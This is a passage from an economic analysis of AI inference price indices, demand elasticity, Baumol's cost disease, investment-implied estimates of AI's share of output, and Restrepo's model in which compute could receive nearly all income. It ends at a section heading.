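Korinek and McKelvey build a price index by grouping the models on OpenRouter into tiers of capability and tracking the cheapest model in each tier. The price per token at fixed capability fell by 97% a year, or 35-fold. But answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price of an answer fell by 94% a year, or 16-fold (35 divided by 2.2). The index uses the price of the tokens customers send to a model, so it could be wrong if the price of the tokens the model generates, which is higher, moved differently.

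*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) directly estimates the cost of answering a question. It tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. This method needs no separate correction for longer answers, because the cost of a question already includes them.

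The 13-fold and 16-fold estimates are close partly because both follow the cheapest option available. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead covers the whole range of models. Zhu estimates each model's capability from benchmark scores, then uses a regression to find how list prices per token changed at constant capability. These prices fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scores give central estimates from 29% to 59%.

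Zhu also calculated an index that compares each model's price only with its own earlier price, as statistical agencies often do. It fell by just 7% a year, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, and this kind of index doesn't count the improvement.

Timing explains some of the gap between Zhu's 40% fall and the much faster ones. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found that list prices dropped sharply between mid-2023 and early 2024, before Zhu's period begins. The age of a capability matters too. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls by 66% a quarter at first, but by 32% a quarter two years later. An index with many older capabilities will therefore fall more slowly.

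The choice of models and tests can change the estimated price decline just as much. For 56 models with usage data, Zhu found that prices fell 86% in 2025, or 95% when weighted by usage. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct solution fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

None of these indices measures what the average customer pays. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter stayed roughly constant in 2025, although the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold. Customers kept moving to better models instead of buying the old capability for less.

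### What the 2025 figures show about demand

Korinek and McKelvey calculated the quantity of inference by dividing their estimates of spending by their price index, rather than by counting use directly. The 39-fold growth in quantity is therefore the 2.4-fold growth in spending multiplied by the 16-fold fall in price. A different price index would change the estimated quantity but not spending or inference's share of GDP.

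If the lower price had caused all the extra use, the price elasticity of demand would be

ln(39) ÷ ln(16) = 1.3.

The table repeats the calculation with the other indices. Zhu's rates cover a slightly later period, so those rows are approximate.

| Price index | Yearly fall in price | Implied growth in quantity | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | 16-fold | 39-fold | 1.3 |
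| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 31-fold | 1.3 |
| Zhu, constant capability | 1.7-fold | 4-fold | 2.7 |
| Zhu, each model compared with itself | 1.07-fold | 2.6-fold | 14 |

No plausible market has an elasticity of 14. The method produces such a figure because it attributes all growth in use to the price cut, including growth from better models, new users and investor-funded services that many people used for free. If the true elasticity were 0.7, as Kim and colleagues assume, a 16-fold price cut would raise use 7-fold, and other causes would have to explain a further 5.5-fold increase. The totals are equally consistent with that explanation and with an elasticity of 1.3.

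Comparing sellers of the same model gives better evidence, because differences in quality between models cannot distort the result. Several companies run identical copies of freely available models, and their prices change from day to day. Demirer and colleagues used these changes to estimate an elasticity just above one. The elasticity for the whole market is probably lower, because a customer who moves to a cheaper seller raises that seller's sales without using any more inference. Demirer and colleagues conclude that lower prices are unlikely to raise total spending much in the short run.

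The long-run response could be stronger, because companies need time to design products around cheaper inference. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, finds that overall demand responds little to price, but use of some very cheap models rose sharply as developers built them into more products. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups and programmers, so other buyers may respond differently.

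The short-run evidence suggests that better models and new users contributed more than lower prices to the rise in spending in 2025. If the average price per token was constant across the market, as it was on OpenRouter, the 2.4-fold rise in spending bought 2.4 times as many tokens. The remaining factor of 16 in the 39-fold increase then came from the higher quality of each token.

Hardware data are consistent with this reading. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better software and smaller models would have had to make each unit of agent-running capacity more than eight times as productive for chips to deliver 39 times as much inference.

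### A formula for the spending share

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers replace one good with another when relative prices change. Suppose people divide their spending between inference and everything else, and let p be the price of inference relative to other prices. If σ is constant,

quantity of inference ÷ quantity of everything else = A × p^(−σ),

where A reflects how useful inference is. Multiplying both sides by p turns quantities into spending. If s is inference's share of all spending, then

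s/(1 − s) = A × p^(1 − σ).

When the relative price falls by a factor of k, this ratio is multiplied by k^(σ − 1). Cheaper inference raises the share if σ is above one and lowers it if σ is below one. If σ is one, quantity grows just enough to offset the lower price. The table keeps A constant and starts from a share of 0.5%, roughly that of inference in the United States in 2025.

| Elasticity of substitution | Share after a 1,000-fold price fall | Share after a million-fold price fall |
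|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.0005% |
| 0.8 | 0.13% | 0.03% |
| 1.0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1.2 | 2% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 83% |

A 1,000-fold fall in price would take less than three years at the rate Roodman and Bye found, but more than 13 years at Zhu's central rate. Over a fall that large, whether the elasticity of demand is 0.8 or 1.2 greatly changes spending, and the studies of demand are not precise enough to tell which is closer.

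While the share is small, σ is almost the same as the price elasticity of demand. The exact relationship in this model is

price elasticity = σ × (1 − s) + s.

With σ at 1.5, the price elasticity is almost 1.5 when inference is 0.5% of spending, but only 1.05 when it is 90%, because people then have little other spending left to divert to inference.

Neither σ nor A is likely to stay constant. Cheap inference may first replace things that are easy to replace, such as routine translation, and this would lower σ because what remains is harder to replace. Better models raise A by making inference useful for more work, so the share can rise for years even if σ is below one, and this may have happened in 2025.

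### The semiconductor comparison

The closest historical case is semiconductors, whose share of GDP stayed fairly stable through decades of falling prices. Korinek and McKelvey give no yearly figures for this share, but they compare the industry's experience to immiserising growth, in which a country exports more but earns little from it because its export prices fall.

The formula implies that the elasticity must have been close to one. Roodman and Bye find that AI is getting cheaper six times as fast as computing did, which implies that computing became about 35% cheaper each year. Over 40 years, that compounds to a 27-million-fold fall in price. With no other changes, the ratio of spending on computing to other spending would have risen about 170-fold if the elasticity were 1.3, and fallen by the same factor if it were 0.7. Even an elasticity of 1.04 would have doubled the ratio.

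This calculation does not separate people's response to price from the invention of new uses. Personal computers, mobile phones and the internet all raised the demand for chips (A in the formula). The elasticity of substitution may have been well below one, with new uses making up the difference. If the same is true of AI, its share would stay stable only with a steady supply of new uses, and would rise only if they arrived even faster.

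Inference's share of US GDP more than doubled in both 2024 and 2025, so it has not yet levelled off as the semiconductor industry's share did once that industry matured. This is weak evidence about the long run, because any new industry's share has to rise at first, as semiconductors' did.

Korinek and McKelvey give a stronger reason why AI might differ. Faster chips mainly helped people do more, so the number of people and their time limited how much the economy could gain. AI could do the work itself. Employers would then pay for it partly with money they now spend on wages, a far larger sum than they have ever spent on chips.

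### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol argued in the 1960s that industries with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet needs as many musicians and as much time to play a piece as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people cut back on concerts by less than the price rises, they spend a larger share of their income on them.

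*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) applies the idea to computing with an imaginary economy that makes only information and handicrafts. Productivity grows quickly in information and slowly in handicrafts. Suppose people start by spending half their money on each, and information then becomes ten times cheaper relative to handicrafts. Information's share of spending falls to 24% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, but rises to 76% if it is 1.5.

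The elasticity also determines how fast the whole economy can grow. If it is below one, handicrafts eventually take nearly all spending, and growth in total consumption slows to the rate of productivity growth in handicrafts, so further progress in information hardly affects it. If it is above one, spending shifts to information, and growth rises towards the rate of productivity growth in that sector. Nordhaus calls this second case "Baumol's cost euphoria".

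Nordhaus used US data to test whether computing was about to accelerate growth sharply, and concluded that it was not. Four of the six predictions he tested had the wrong sign, according to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*. The tests predate modern AI models, so they show that earlier computers were poor substitutes for other inputs, but AI may differ.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the argument to tasks instead of goods. In their model, production requires many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, and machines gradually take over more of them. Once a machine does a task, the task becomes cheap and its share of spending shrinks. Spending shifts to the work that still needs people, which limits growth because output cannot expand without it.

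Automation also has an opposite effect in the model, because each newly automated task moves spending from people to machines. The two effects can balance, keeping the machines' share of income constant even as the fraction of tasks they perform approaches 100%. AI's share therefore depends both on how quickly it takes over new tasks and on how cheaply it does the old ones. This balance requires some tasks to remain for people. Later sections cover models in which AI replaces all labour.

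For example, suppose AI writes a company's software for almost nothing, but people must still meet customers and approve each release. The company will spend little on programming and most of its budget on meetings and approvals. If AI can later handle the approvals, the company will pay for AI to do them, and AI's share of the budget will rise until AI approvals also become cheap.

### When AI competes with wages

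So far the price of AI has fallen mainly because models compete with each other. Korinek and McKelvey argue that once AI is useful across the economy, buyers may compare its price with human wages instead of with the price of other models. The price could then fall more slowly, or even rise, and growth in AI's capacity would show up much more directly in GDP.

Suppose a report takes an employee an hour and costs $50 in wages, while a model can write an equally good one with $2 of computing. If some chips are idle, a rival can offer the report for $3, and competition pushes the price towards $2. If every chip is busy, customers bid against one another for the computing and might pay almost $50, less the cost of checking the work. A million reports would bring in about $2 million in the first case and up to $50 million in the second, for the same amount of inference.

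Human wages limit what AI companies can charge for work that people can also do, but companies can charge close to that limit only if computing is scarce or they face little competition. High prices would also encourage companies to build more chips and data centres, and prices would stay high only while demand for AI work at those prices kept pace with the new capacity. If AI pushed wages down, the limit would fall.

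Some evidence from 2026 fits the start of such a shift. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%, although chips normally lose value as better ones appear. Zhu's index of list prices at constant capability rose by about 5% between January and July, but the interval runs from a 17% fall to a 32% rise, so the pause in its decline could be an accident of which models appeared in those months. A temporary shortage of memory could also explain the higher chip rents, even if AI companies were still competing only with one another.

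Other evidence suggests that companies can't price AI against wages. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given benchmark score. If companies could price against wages, prices should hold up in that period, because few rivals can offer the new capability. Competition is also strong at the cheaper end of the market. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 companies selling access to some of the same freely available models, at prices about 90% below those of closed models with similar benchmark scores. But these cheaper models handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, so developers of closed models have some power to charge more.

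The clearest sign of a shift would be that the price of completed work held steady while the cost of the computing behind it kept falling, which would widen AI companies' profit margins. Prices would also begin to follow pay, so that work that takes a lawyer an hour would cost more than work that takes a data entry clerk an hour, even if both used the same amount of computing. This shift cannot be detected from benchmark scores and token prices. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task but could not establish whether it was rising or falling, partly because the data covered each model's token use at only one time, in the summer of 2026. Monthly data on token use would help, as would records of what customers paid for finished jobs and what human workers charged for the same work.

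## Estimating AI's share of output from investment

Companies' investment plans offer another way to estimate how much AI will produce. A company that builds a data centre presumably expects to earn back the cost, so the amount it spends indicates how much output it expects. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, apply this reasoning to five US technology firms. They calculate that productivity in the AI sector must rise about 2.7-fold to justify the spending expected through 2027. AI would then produce 8% of output soon after 2030. One more gain of the same size would raise that share to 19%, and a second would raise it to 39%. Only the 8% estimate is based on the spending data alone, because the further gains are an assumption.

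### What the five companies spend

The companies' combined capital spending was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter took most of their 2026 figures from the companies' forecasts. No company had issued formal guidance for 2027, so they estimated that year's spending from contracts, leases and public statements. The table compares their figures, in billions of dollars, with the October guidance collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

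| Company | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, Wachter and Wachter | 2026, October guidance | 2027, Wachter and Wachter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | – | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | – | 1,090 |

The first four companies spent more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their full-year guidance totals $720–740 billion, compared with $690 billion in Wachter and Wachter's forecast. Goldman Sachs expects the five companies to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, and the average analyst expects $1.1 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026). Wachter and Wachter's totals are therefore slightly low.

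They put the 2026 spending at 2.4% of US GDP, three times Epoch AI's estimate of US investment in AI in the first quarter. In that quarter the five companies spent at an annual rate of about $600 billion, compared with Epoch AI's $250 billion. The companies' total is higher because it includes data centres abroad, Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud servers.

### How investment implies a 2.7-fold gain

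Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector produces

Y = z^(1 − α) × K^α,

where Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and chips, and z is productivity, which here also includes the contribution of workers. The exponent α is the share of the sector's income that goes to the owners of capital, which they set at one third.

In this model, AI productivity can jump suddenly, which they call a boom. Data centres then earn more than they cost, so companies build more of them until another one would only just pay for itself:

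α × (z/K)^(1 − α) = r + δ.

The left side is the extra output from one more dollar of capital. The right side is the yearly cost of that dollar, which is the return investors require (r, 15%) plus the loss of value as equipment ages (δ, 25%). Since the right side stays the same, z/K must return to its old value after a boom. If productivity rises 2.7-fold, capital must also rise 2.7-fold, so the growth of capital indicates the productivity gain that companies expect.

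The calculation starts with the capital they owned in 2022. If that year's $155 billion only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, they owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion. Wachter and Wachter simplify by supposing that all the expansion happens in the first year. For a productivity gain of g, the companies must replace $155 billion of old equipment, expand their capital from $620 billion to $620 billion × g, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

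155 + 620 × (g − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × g = 2,452.

The solution is g = 2.69. The three terms come to $155 billion, $1,047 billion and $1,250 billion.

With a yearly cost of 40% and a capital share of one third, each dollar of AI capital must produce $1.20 of output a year. The AI sector's output therefore rises from about $740 billion to $2 trillion, while the rest of the economy's output stays at about $23.4 trillion. AI's share rises from 3.1% to about 8%, and GDP is 5% larger than it would otherwise be. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter compared the yearly effect on growth to that of the 1990s computing boom.

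### Three scenarios for the years after 2027

Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another boom in 2029 and, independently, a 50% chance in 2030. Each boom would raise AI productivity by the same factor of 2.7. After 2030, the chance of a boom is 4% a year.

| Scenario | Further booms by 2030 | Probability | AI's share of output after 2030 | Addition to GDP | Expected share in 2050 (10th–90th percentile) |
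|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 8% | 5% | 20% (8–39%) |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19% | 20% | about 36% (19–63%), calculated |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | 57% (39–82%) |

With other output held fixed, each boom multiplies the ratio of AI output to other output by 2.7. The ratio is 0.09 in the moderate scenario, 0.23 with one further boom and 0.63 with two. Converting these ratios to AI's shares of total output and weighting the shares by their probabilities gives an average of 21%.

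The expected shares for 2050 are averages of very different outcomes. In 44% of the simulations, no boom occurs after 2030, so the most likely single result in the moderate scenario is an AI share still at 8% in 2050. Simulations with two or more booms raise the average to 20%.

Wachter and Wachter infer the 4% yearly probability of a boom from the stock market. They subtract the S&P 500's dividend yield of about 1% from a required real return of about 8%, which leaves 7% as the yearly growth investors expect. A boom adds 169% to productivity, so a 4% chance each year gives expected growth of about 7%. This method attributes to AI a growth rate inferred from the whole stock market. It also leaves out share buybacks, so it probably overstates expected growth.

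In the moderate scenario, AI investment falls to $441 billion a year, 60% below the estimate for 2027. With one further boom, it settles at $1,186 billion a year. In this model, companies would keep spending at the 2027 rate only if AI made at least one more leap.

"Singularity" here means that GDP is 58% larger, although the word often means growth without any obvious limit. Some company leaders expect more. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has described "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million additional workers producing $52 trillion a year, which would take about three further booms instead of two.

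### Are the companies right?

The calculation shows what companies must believe for their spending to make sense, and Wachter and Wachter accept that those beliefs could be wrong. Jessica Wachter agreed, when asked, that the method assumes the investments are rational, but argued that the largest companies have mostly invested well over the past 20 years. She also pointed out that the fibre-optic cables laid in the 1990s, widely considered an overinvestment, eventually came into use. Wachter and Wachter make a similar point about American railways, which abandoned 63% of their track, but only decades after it was built. These comparisons are of limited help because Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts four years. Cables and track could still be used if demand came late, but most of today's chips will be obsolete if it comes ten years late.

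Companies may also be competing for the same customers. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required gain ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. Every company thus expects to grow a lot, but the calculation doesn't show that all five can succeed together. If each builds for customers that only one of them will win, the total overstates what the sector will produce. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that output would be lower if some of the companies failed. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* likewise concludes that overbuilding would make the 2.7-fold estimate too high.

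The formula also simplifies the timing by placing all the expansion in 2024. Three quarters of the spending comes in 2026 and 2027, so less of the equipment will have worn out by the end of 2027 than the formula implies. A year-by-year calculation gives a capital stock of $2,160 billion at that point, 3.5 times the stock in 2022, so the productivity gain would also have to be 3.5-fold. Wachter and Wachter note that later spending implies a larger boom.

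Wachter and Wachter also assume that companies do not foresee the 50% chance of another boom until 2028. If companies already expected it in 2027, some of their spending would be preparation for a gain that had not yet happened. The Wachters expect this to make the estimated boom "somewhat" smaller, but the effect is large in their equations, where a 1.9-fold gain would be enough to explain the same spending.

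Jessica Wachter justified the 50% annual probability of a boom by arguing that nobody knows what will happen and that a coin flip is the most uncertain event possible. But a 50% chance each year implies a 75% chance of at least one boom in two years. Someone equally ignorant about the two years as a whole could put that chance at 50%, which is equivalent to 29% a year. AI's average share after 2030 would then be 15% instead of 21%. There is also no evidence that a further boom would be as large as the first. When her interviewer suggested using a lower probability, Wachter recommended the paper's accompanying spreadsheet, in which readers can enter their own assumptions.

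### What the share includes

The 3.1% starting share is far larger than other estimates of the AI economy. Korinek and McKelvey put AI GDP at 0.15% of US GDP in 2023. Wachter and Wachter count everything the five companies spent in 2022 as AI investment, including $64 billion by Amazon, which runs warehouses and delivery networks. They reply that a smaller starting sector would imply a larger boom. If only $50 billion of the 2022 spending was for AI, and the other $105 billion a year continued unchanged, the required gain would rise to 6.2-fold. AI's share in the moderate scenario would still fall slightly, to 6%, because it depends mainly on how much equipment companies have by 2027. The higher scenarios would change much more because each further boom would also be 6.2-fold, and after two further booms AI would produce 71% of output.

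Wachter and Wachter also compare worldwide spending with American output, and call the ratios approximate. Epoch AI's estimate of US investment in AI was about 40% of the five companies' worldwide spending in the same quarter. If that percentage applied to the five companies' capital throughout, AI's share in the moderate scenario would be 3%.

The assumed capital share of one third matters just as much. This value is conventional for a whole economy, and it means that data centre owners receive only a third of what the AI sector produces, or about 3% of all output in the moderate scenario and 13% in the highest. The rest would go to everything else in the sector, such as staff and the models. AI companies probably rely more heavily on capital than the economy as a whole does. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense, for example, was 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If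 the capital share were two thirds, the same investment would require half as much output, and AI's share of output in the moderate scenario would be 4%.

Goldman Sachs estimates the revenue that data-centre owners need. Its calculation, reported by 赵 in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, covers $1.73 trillion of spending in 2026 and 2027 by the same five companies and SpaceX. To earn a 15% return, they would need revenue of about $470 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, or 1.5% of US GDP. That is less than a quarter of the $2 trillion that Wachter and Wachter's AI sector produces with a similar amount of capital. Goldman Sachs assumes that computing equipment lasts five years and buildings 15. The required revenue covers only depreciation, running costs and the return. It would be much higher if chips lasted only three years, because depreciation already accounts for $276 billion a year of it.

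Finally, Wachter and Wachter add AI output to other output without letting its relative price fall. This matters little for the first boom, because companies invest according to the revenue they expect. If prices fall, the quantity of AI output must grow more than 2.7-fold to produce the same revenue. But the assumption matters a great deal for further booms. If each one cut the relative price of AI output 2.7-fold, and the elasticity of substitution were 1.5, AI's share would rise to 12% after one further boom and 19% after two. Wachter and Wachter recognise that AI's growth could stall if other work limits it, and treat this as part of the uncertainty about whether more booms arrive. But none of their scenarios include a fall in AI's share as AI becomes cheaper, which would happen with an elasticity below one.

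The table shows the effect of each change separately. Wachter and Wachter calculated the published results and the row for slower ageing. The other figures are approximate recalculations using their equations.

| Assumption changed | Gain per boom | Moderate | One further boom | Two further booms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (published result) | 2.7-fold | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| Latest 2026 guidance, and $1.2 trillion in 2027 | 2.8-fold | 8% | 21% | 42% |
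| Capital followed year by year | 3.5-fold | 10% | 28% | 58% |
| Companies expect another boom by 2027 | 1.9-fold | 6% | 10% | 18% |
| Equipment loses 15% of its value a year | 2.2-fold | 8% | 17% | 31% |
| Only $50 billion of 2022 spending was for AI | 6.2-fold | 6% | 28% | 71% |
| Only two fifths of spending is US AI investment | 2.7-fold | 3% | 8% | 20% |
| Capital receives two thirds of AI income | 2.7-fold | 4% | 11% | 24% |
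| AI's price falls with each further boom, elasticity 1.5 | 2.7-fold | 8% | 12% | 19% |

The moderate share stays between 3% and 10%, while the share after two further booms ranges from 18% to 71%. Investment data therefore support a single-digit share around 2030, if the companies' expectations prove right. They provide little evidence about whether AI could later produce a third or more of output.

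### A much lower estimate from tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He adds up the savings on individual tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, total factor productivity would rise by 0.75%.

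The 5% addition to GDP in the moderate scenario is more than seven times Acemoglu's figure, but part of it comes from building more data centres, which his measure, total factor productivity, excludes. With capital held fixed, Wachter and Wachter's boom raises AI output by 93%. Because the sector starts at 3.1% of the economy, this adds 2.9% to GDP, about four times Acemoglu's figure. Wachter and Wachter also expect the gain by 2030, in less than ten years.

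The AI sector can also be fairly large even when the productivity gain is small. If AI companies in the example above charged 85% of the old cost for the tasks they took over, their sales would be about 4% of GDP, even though the economy gained only 0.75%. Wachter and Wachter get a larger gain partly because, in their model, all the new AI output adds to the work people already do and replaces none of it. They also leave out any benefit to other industries from cheaper AI. Jessica Wachter agreed that this omission makes their GDP estimate too low, but including the benefit would lower AI's share by making the rest of the economy larger.

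Early evidence suggests that Acemoglu's estimate is too low. According to *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元* (龙, 2026), Goldman Sachs cited a survey in June 2026 in which workers put their cumulative productivity gain from AI at 2.2%, up from 1.6% a year earlier. If labour accounts for two thirds of costs, as in Wachter and Wachter's model, the latest figure corresponds to a gain of about 1.5% in total factor productivity, twice what Acemoglu expected over a decade. At the same pace, the gain would reach about 3% in 2030, close to the moderate scenario. However, workers may overestimate how much AI helps them, and the time they save does not always become extra output. In the same report, only 2% of companies had quantified how much AI productivity gains added to their earnings.

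## Whether compute could receive nearly all income

The case that AI could one day produce most of a country's output rests on theory rather than investment data. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) shows that if AI can do every kind of work and computing capacity grows without limit, the owners of compute will eventually receive almost all income. The mathematics is short, so most of the dispute is about whether the assumptions fit the real economy.

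### The two premises

Restrepo first assumes that AI becomes able to do all valuable work with a finite amount of compute, and calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI). For each type of work, a number α gives the compute needed to match one unit of human work, and α is infinite if no AI can do the work. Under this assumption, every α eventually settles at a finite value, which can be enormous. Restrepo argues, for example, that enough compute could make up for any lack of human warmth in an AI therapist by providing a service that is always available, never tires and knows the patient perfectly.

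Restrepo also assumes that compute grows without limit. The paper cites estimates that the world's computers could perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ now, and that 10⁵⁴ may be possible in the long run. The figure of 10²¹ is already too low. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped TPUs, Google's AI chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Those chips alone can perform about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.

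Under these premises, AI could do all work, but companies may still leave some of it to people if the compute is more valuable for other tasks.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both the amount of the work and the value of an extra unit stay bounded. Possible examples are crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges.

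AI must eventually take on every bottleneck task, though people might still do some of the work alongside it. If only people did one such task while compute expanded everything else, an extra unit of their work would become more and more valuable, because the number of people is fixed. Its value would eventually exceed the finite cost of doing it with compute, and companies would start using AI for it. The value of supplementary work may never reach the cost of doing that work with compute, so people can remain the only ones doing it.

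This is compatible with comparative advantage, the principle that trading partners gain when each specialises in what it does relatively best. The principle doesn't require both partners to specialise. If one is much larger, it may produce everything, including the goods in which the smaller one specialises.

### A two-task example

Suppose 100 people make cabins, and each cabin takes one person-week of design and one of building. Without AI, half of the people design and half build, so they make 50 cabins a week and each person earns the value of half a cabin.

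Now suppose one unit of compute can do a person-week of design, and four units can do a person-week of building. With at least 100 units available, all the people should build, because each of them then saves four units of compute instead of one. A cabin takes five units in total, so

cabins per week = (compute + 4 × 100) ÷ 5.

People and compute are now interchangeable, and their contributions add up. An extra unit of compute produces a fifth of a cabin even if the number of people stays the same. A worker does the job of four units, so competition sets the weekly wage at four-fifths of a cabin. Companies would use compute instead of workers who asked for more, and would outbid each other for workers who earned less.

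| What AI can do | Units of compute | Cabins per week | Paid to workers | Paid to compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Design only | 400 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Design and building | 400 | 160 | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Design and building | 4,000 | 880 | 80 | 800 | 91% |
| Design and building | 40,000 | 8,080 | 80 | 8,000 | 99% |

If AI can design cabins but not build them, output stops at 100 cabins because there are only 100 builders. Additional compute is then worth nothing, and workers receive all the income, which is an extreme case of Baumol's cost disease. Compute's share of income can therefore approach 0% or 100%, depending on whether AI can do the last bottleneck task.

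Suppose another ten people play live music, which customers value at 0.3 cabins per musician per week. Replacing a musician would take four units of compute, which could make 0.8 cabins instead, so nobody automates the music. The musicians keep their jobs, but their pay can't rise above 0.8 cabins, because replacing them would then be worthwhile.

### The general result

The same reasoning works for any number of tasks and skills. If all work is a bottleneck, output eventually becomes

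output = A × (Q + H),

where Q is compute, A is the output from one more unit of it, and H is the compute that would replace the whole workforce. In the example, A is 0.2 and H is 400. The formula requires constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Labour's share of income is

H ÷ (Q + H),

which tends to zero as Q grows and H stays fixed. Compute's share therefore tends to one. Supplementary work adds another term to output, but that term is also bounded, so the limit is the same.

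Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research. Technology then improves as compute grows, so output grows faster than compute. Output does not become infinite in a finite time, and people and compute still add together in the same way.

### What the result leaves open

The theorem gives no date. Restrepo suggests measuring H by multiplying the world's population by the computing power of a human brain, roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. For 8 billion people, H would be between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. The 10 million H100 equivalents that existed in early 2025 could perform about 10²² FLOP per second, so compute would have to grow between 800-fold and 800,000-fold to receive half of all income. If it tripled every year, as it roughly did in 2025, this would take between 6 and 12 years. Reaching 99% would take another four years. The calculation assumes that AI can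 already do all work, that it does so as efficiently as a brain, and that nothing slows the growth of compute.

Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI, assuming that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If wages were lower, a representative group of workers could leave, produce things in the old way and earn more. In the cabin example, total wages rise from 50 to 80. The proof covers workers as a group, so people with particular skills can still earn less.

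The comparison with an economy without AI is also less reassuring because today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from partial to full automation could lower wages, as Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper. In the cabin example, each worker earns a whole cabin a week while AI can only design, but four-fifths of a cabin after AI learns to build. In Restrepo's model, wages can drop suddenly like this when progress in algorithms is the constraint, but if the constraint is a shortage of compute, AI takes over tasks gradually and wages change smoothly.

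Restrepo also defines "compute" broadly in the theorem, as a bundle of computing and energy that can operate machines, so that it covers physical work. A share near 100% could include the income of people who own power stations and robots as well as data centres. It is a share of gross income, before subtracting the cost of replacing chips. The model assumes perfect competition, so developers earn nothing extra for knowing how to turn compute into work. If they could charge for that knowledge, they would receive part of the income that the theorem assigns to compute.

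### Would people keep paying for human work?

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can replace athletes, because people watch sport partly for the human struggle. If people always spent a tenth of their income on human performers, performers would receive a tenth of all income no matter how much compute existed. Their work would be bottleneck work that AI could not do, which Restrepo's first premise rules out.

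In slides for the paper, Restrepo replies that human art and sport compete with AI-generated entertainment, so they are unlikely to be bottlenecks. He adds that even if everyone considered some form of art infinitely valuable, it would support growing wages for only a select few. This second point is about inequality among workers. It does not support the claim that compute would eventually receive nearly all income, because a star's pay is still labour income.

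Thompson and colleagues concede that growth does not require AI to do everything. AI only needs to do a set of tasks that can expand output without limit while the other tasks stay fixed. This weaker condition guarantees growth, but for compute's share of income to approach 100%, spending on work that only people can do must also grow more slowly than total income.

Spending patterns change as people get richer, which is another reason to question constant returns. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that people with higher incomes spend a larger share on healthcare, education and entertainment. They may also have enough of some goods, or want others mainly because few people can have them. These shifts would protect labour's share only if customers insisted on human doctors, teachers or performers. If they accepted AI versions, the extra spending would go to compute. Some people may also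 want to work for its own sake, which they could not do under full automation.

### Would companies keep adding compute?

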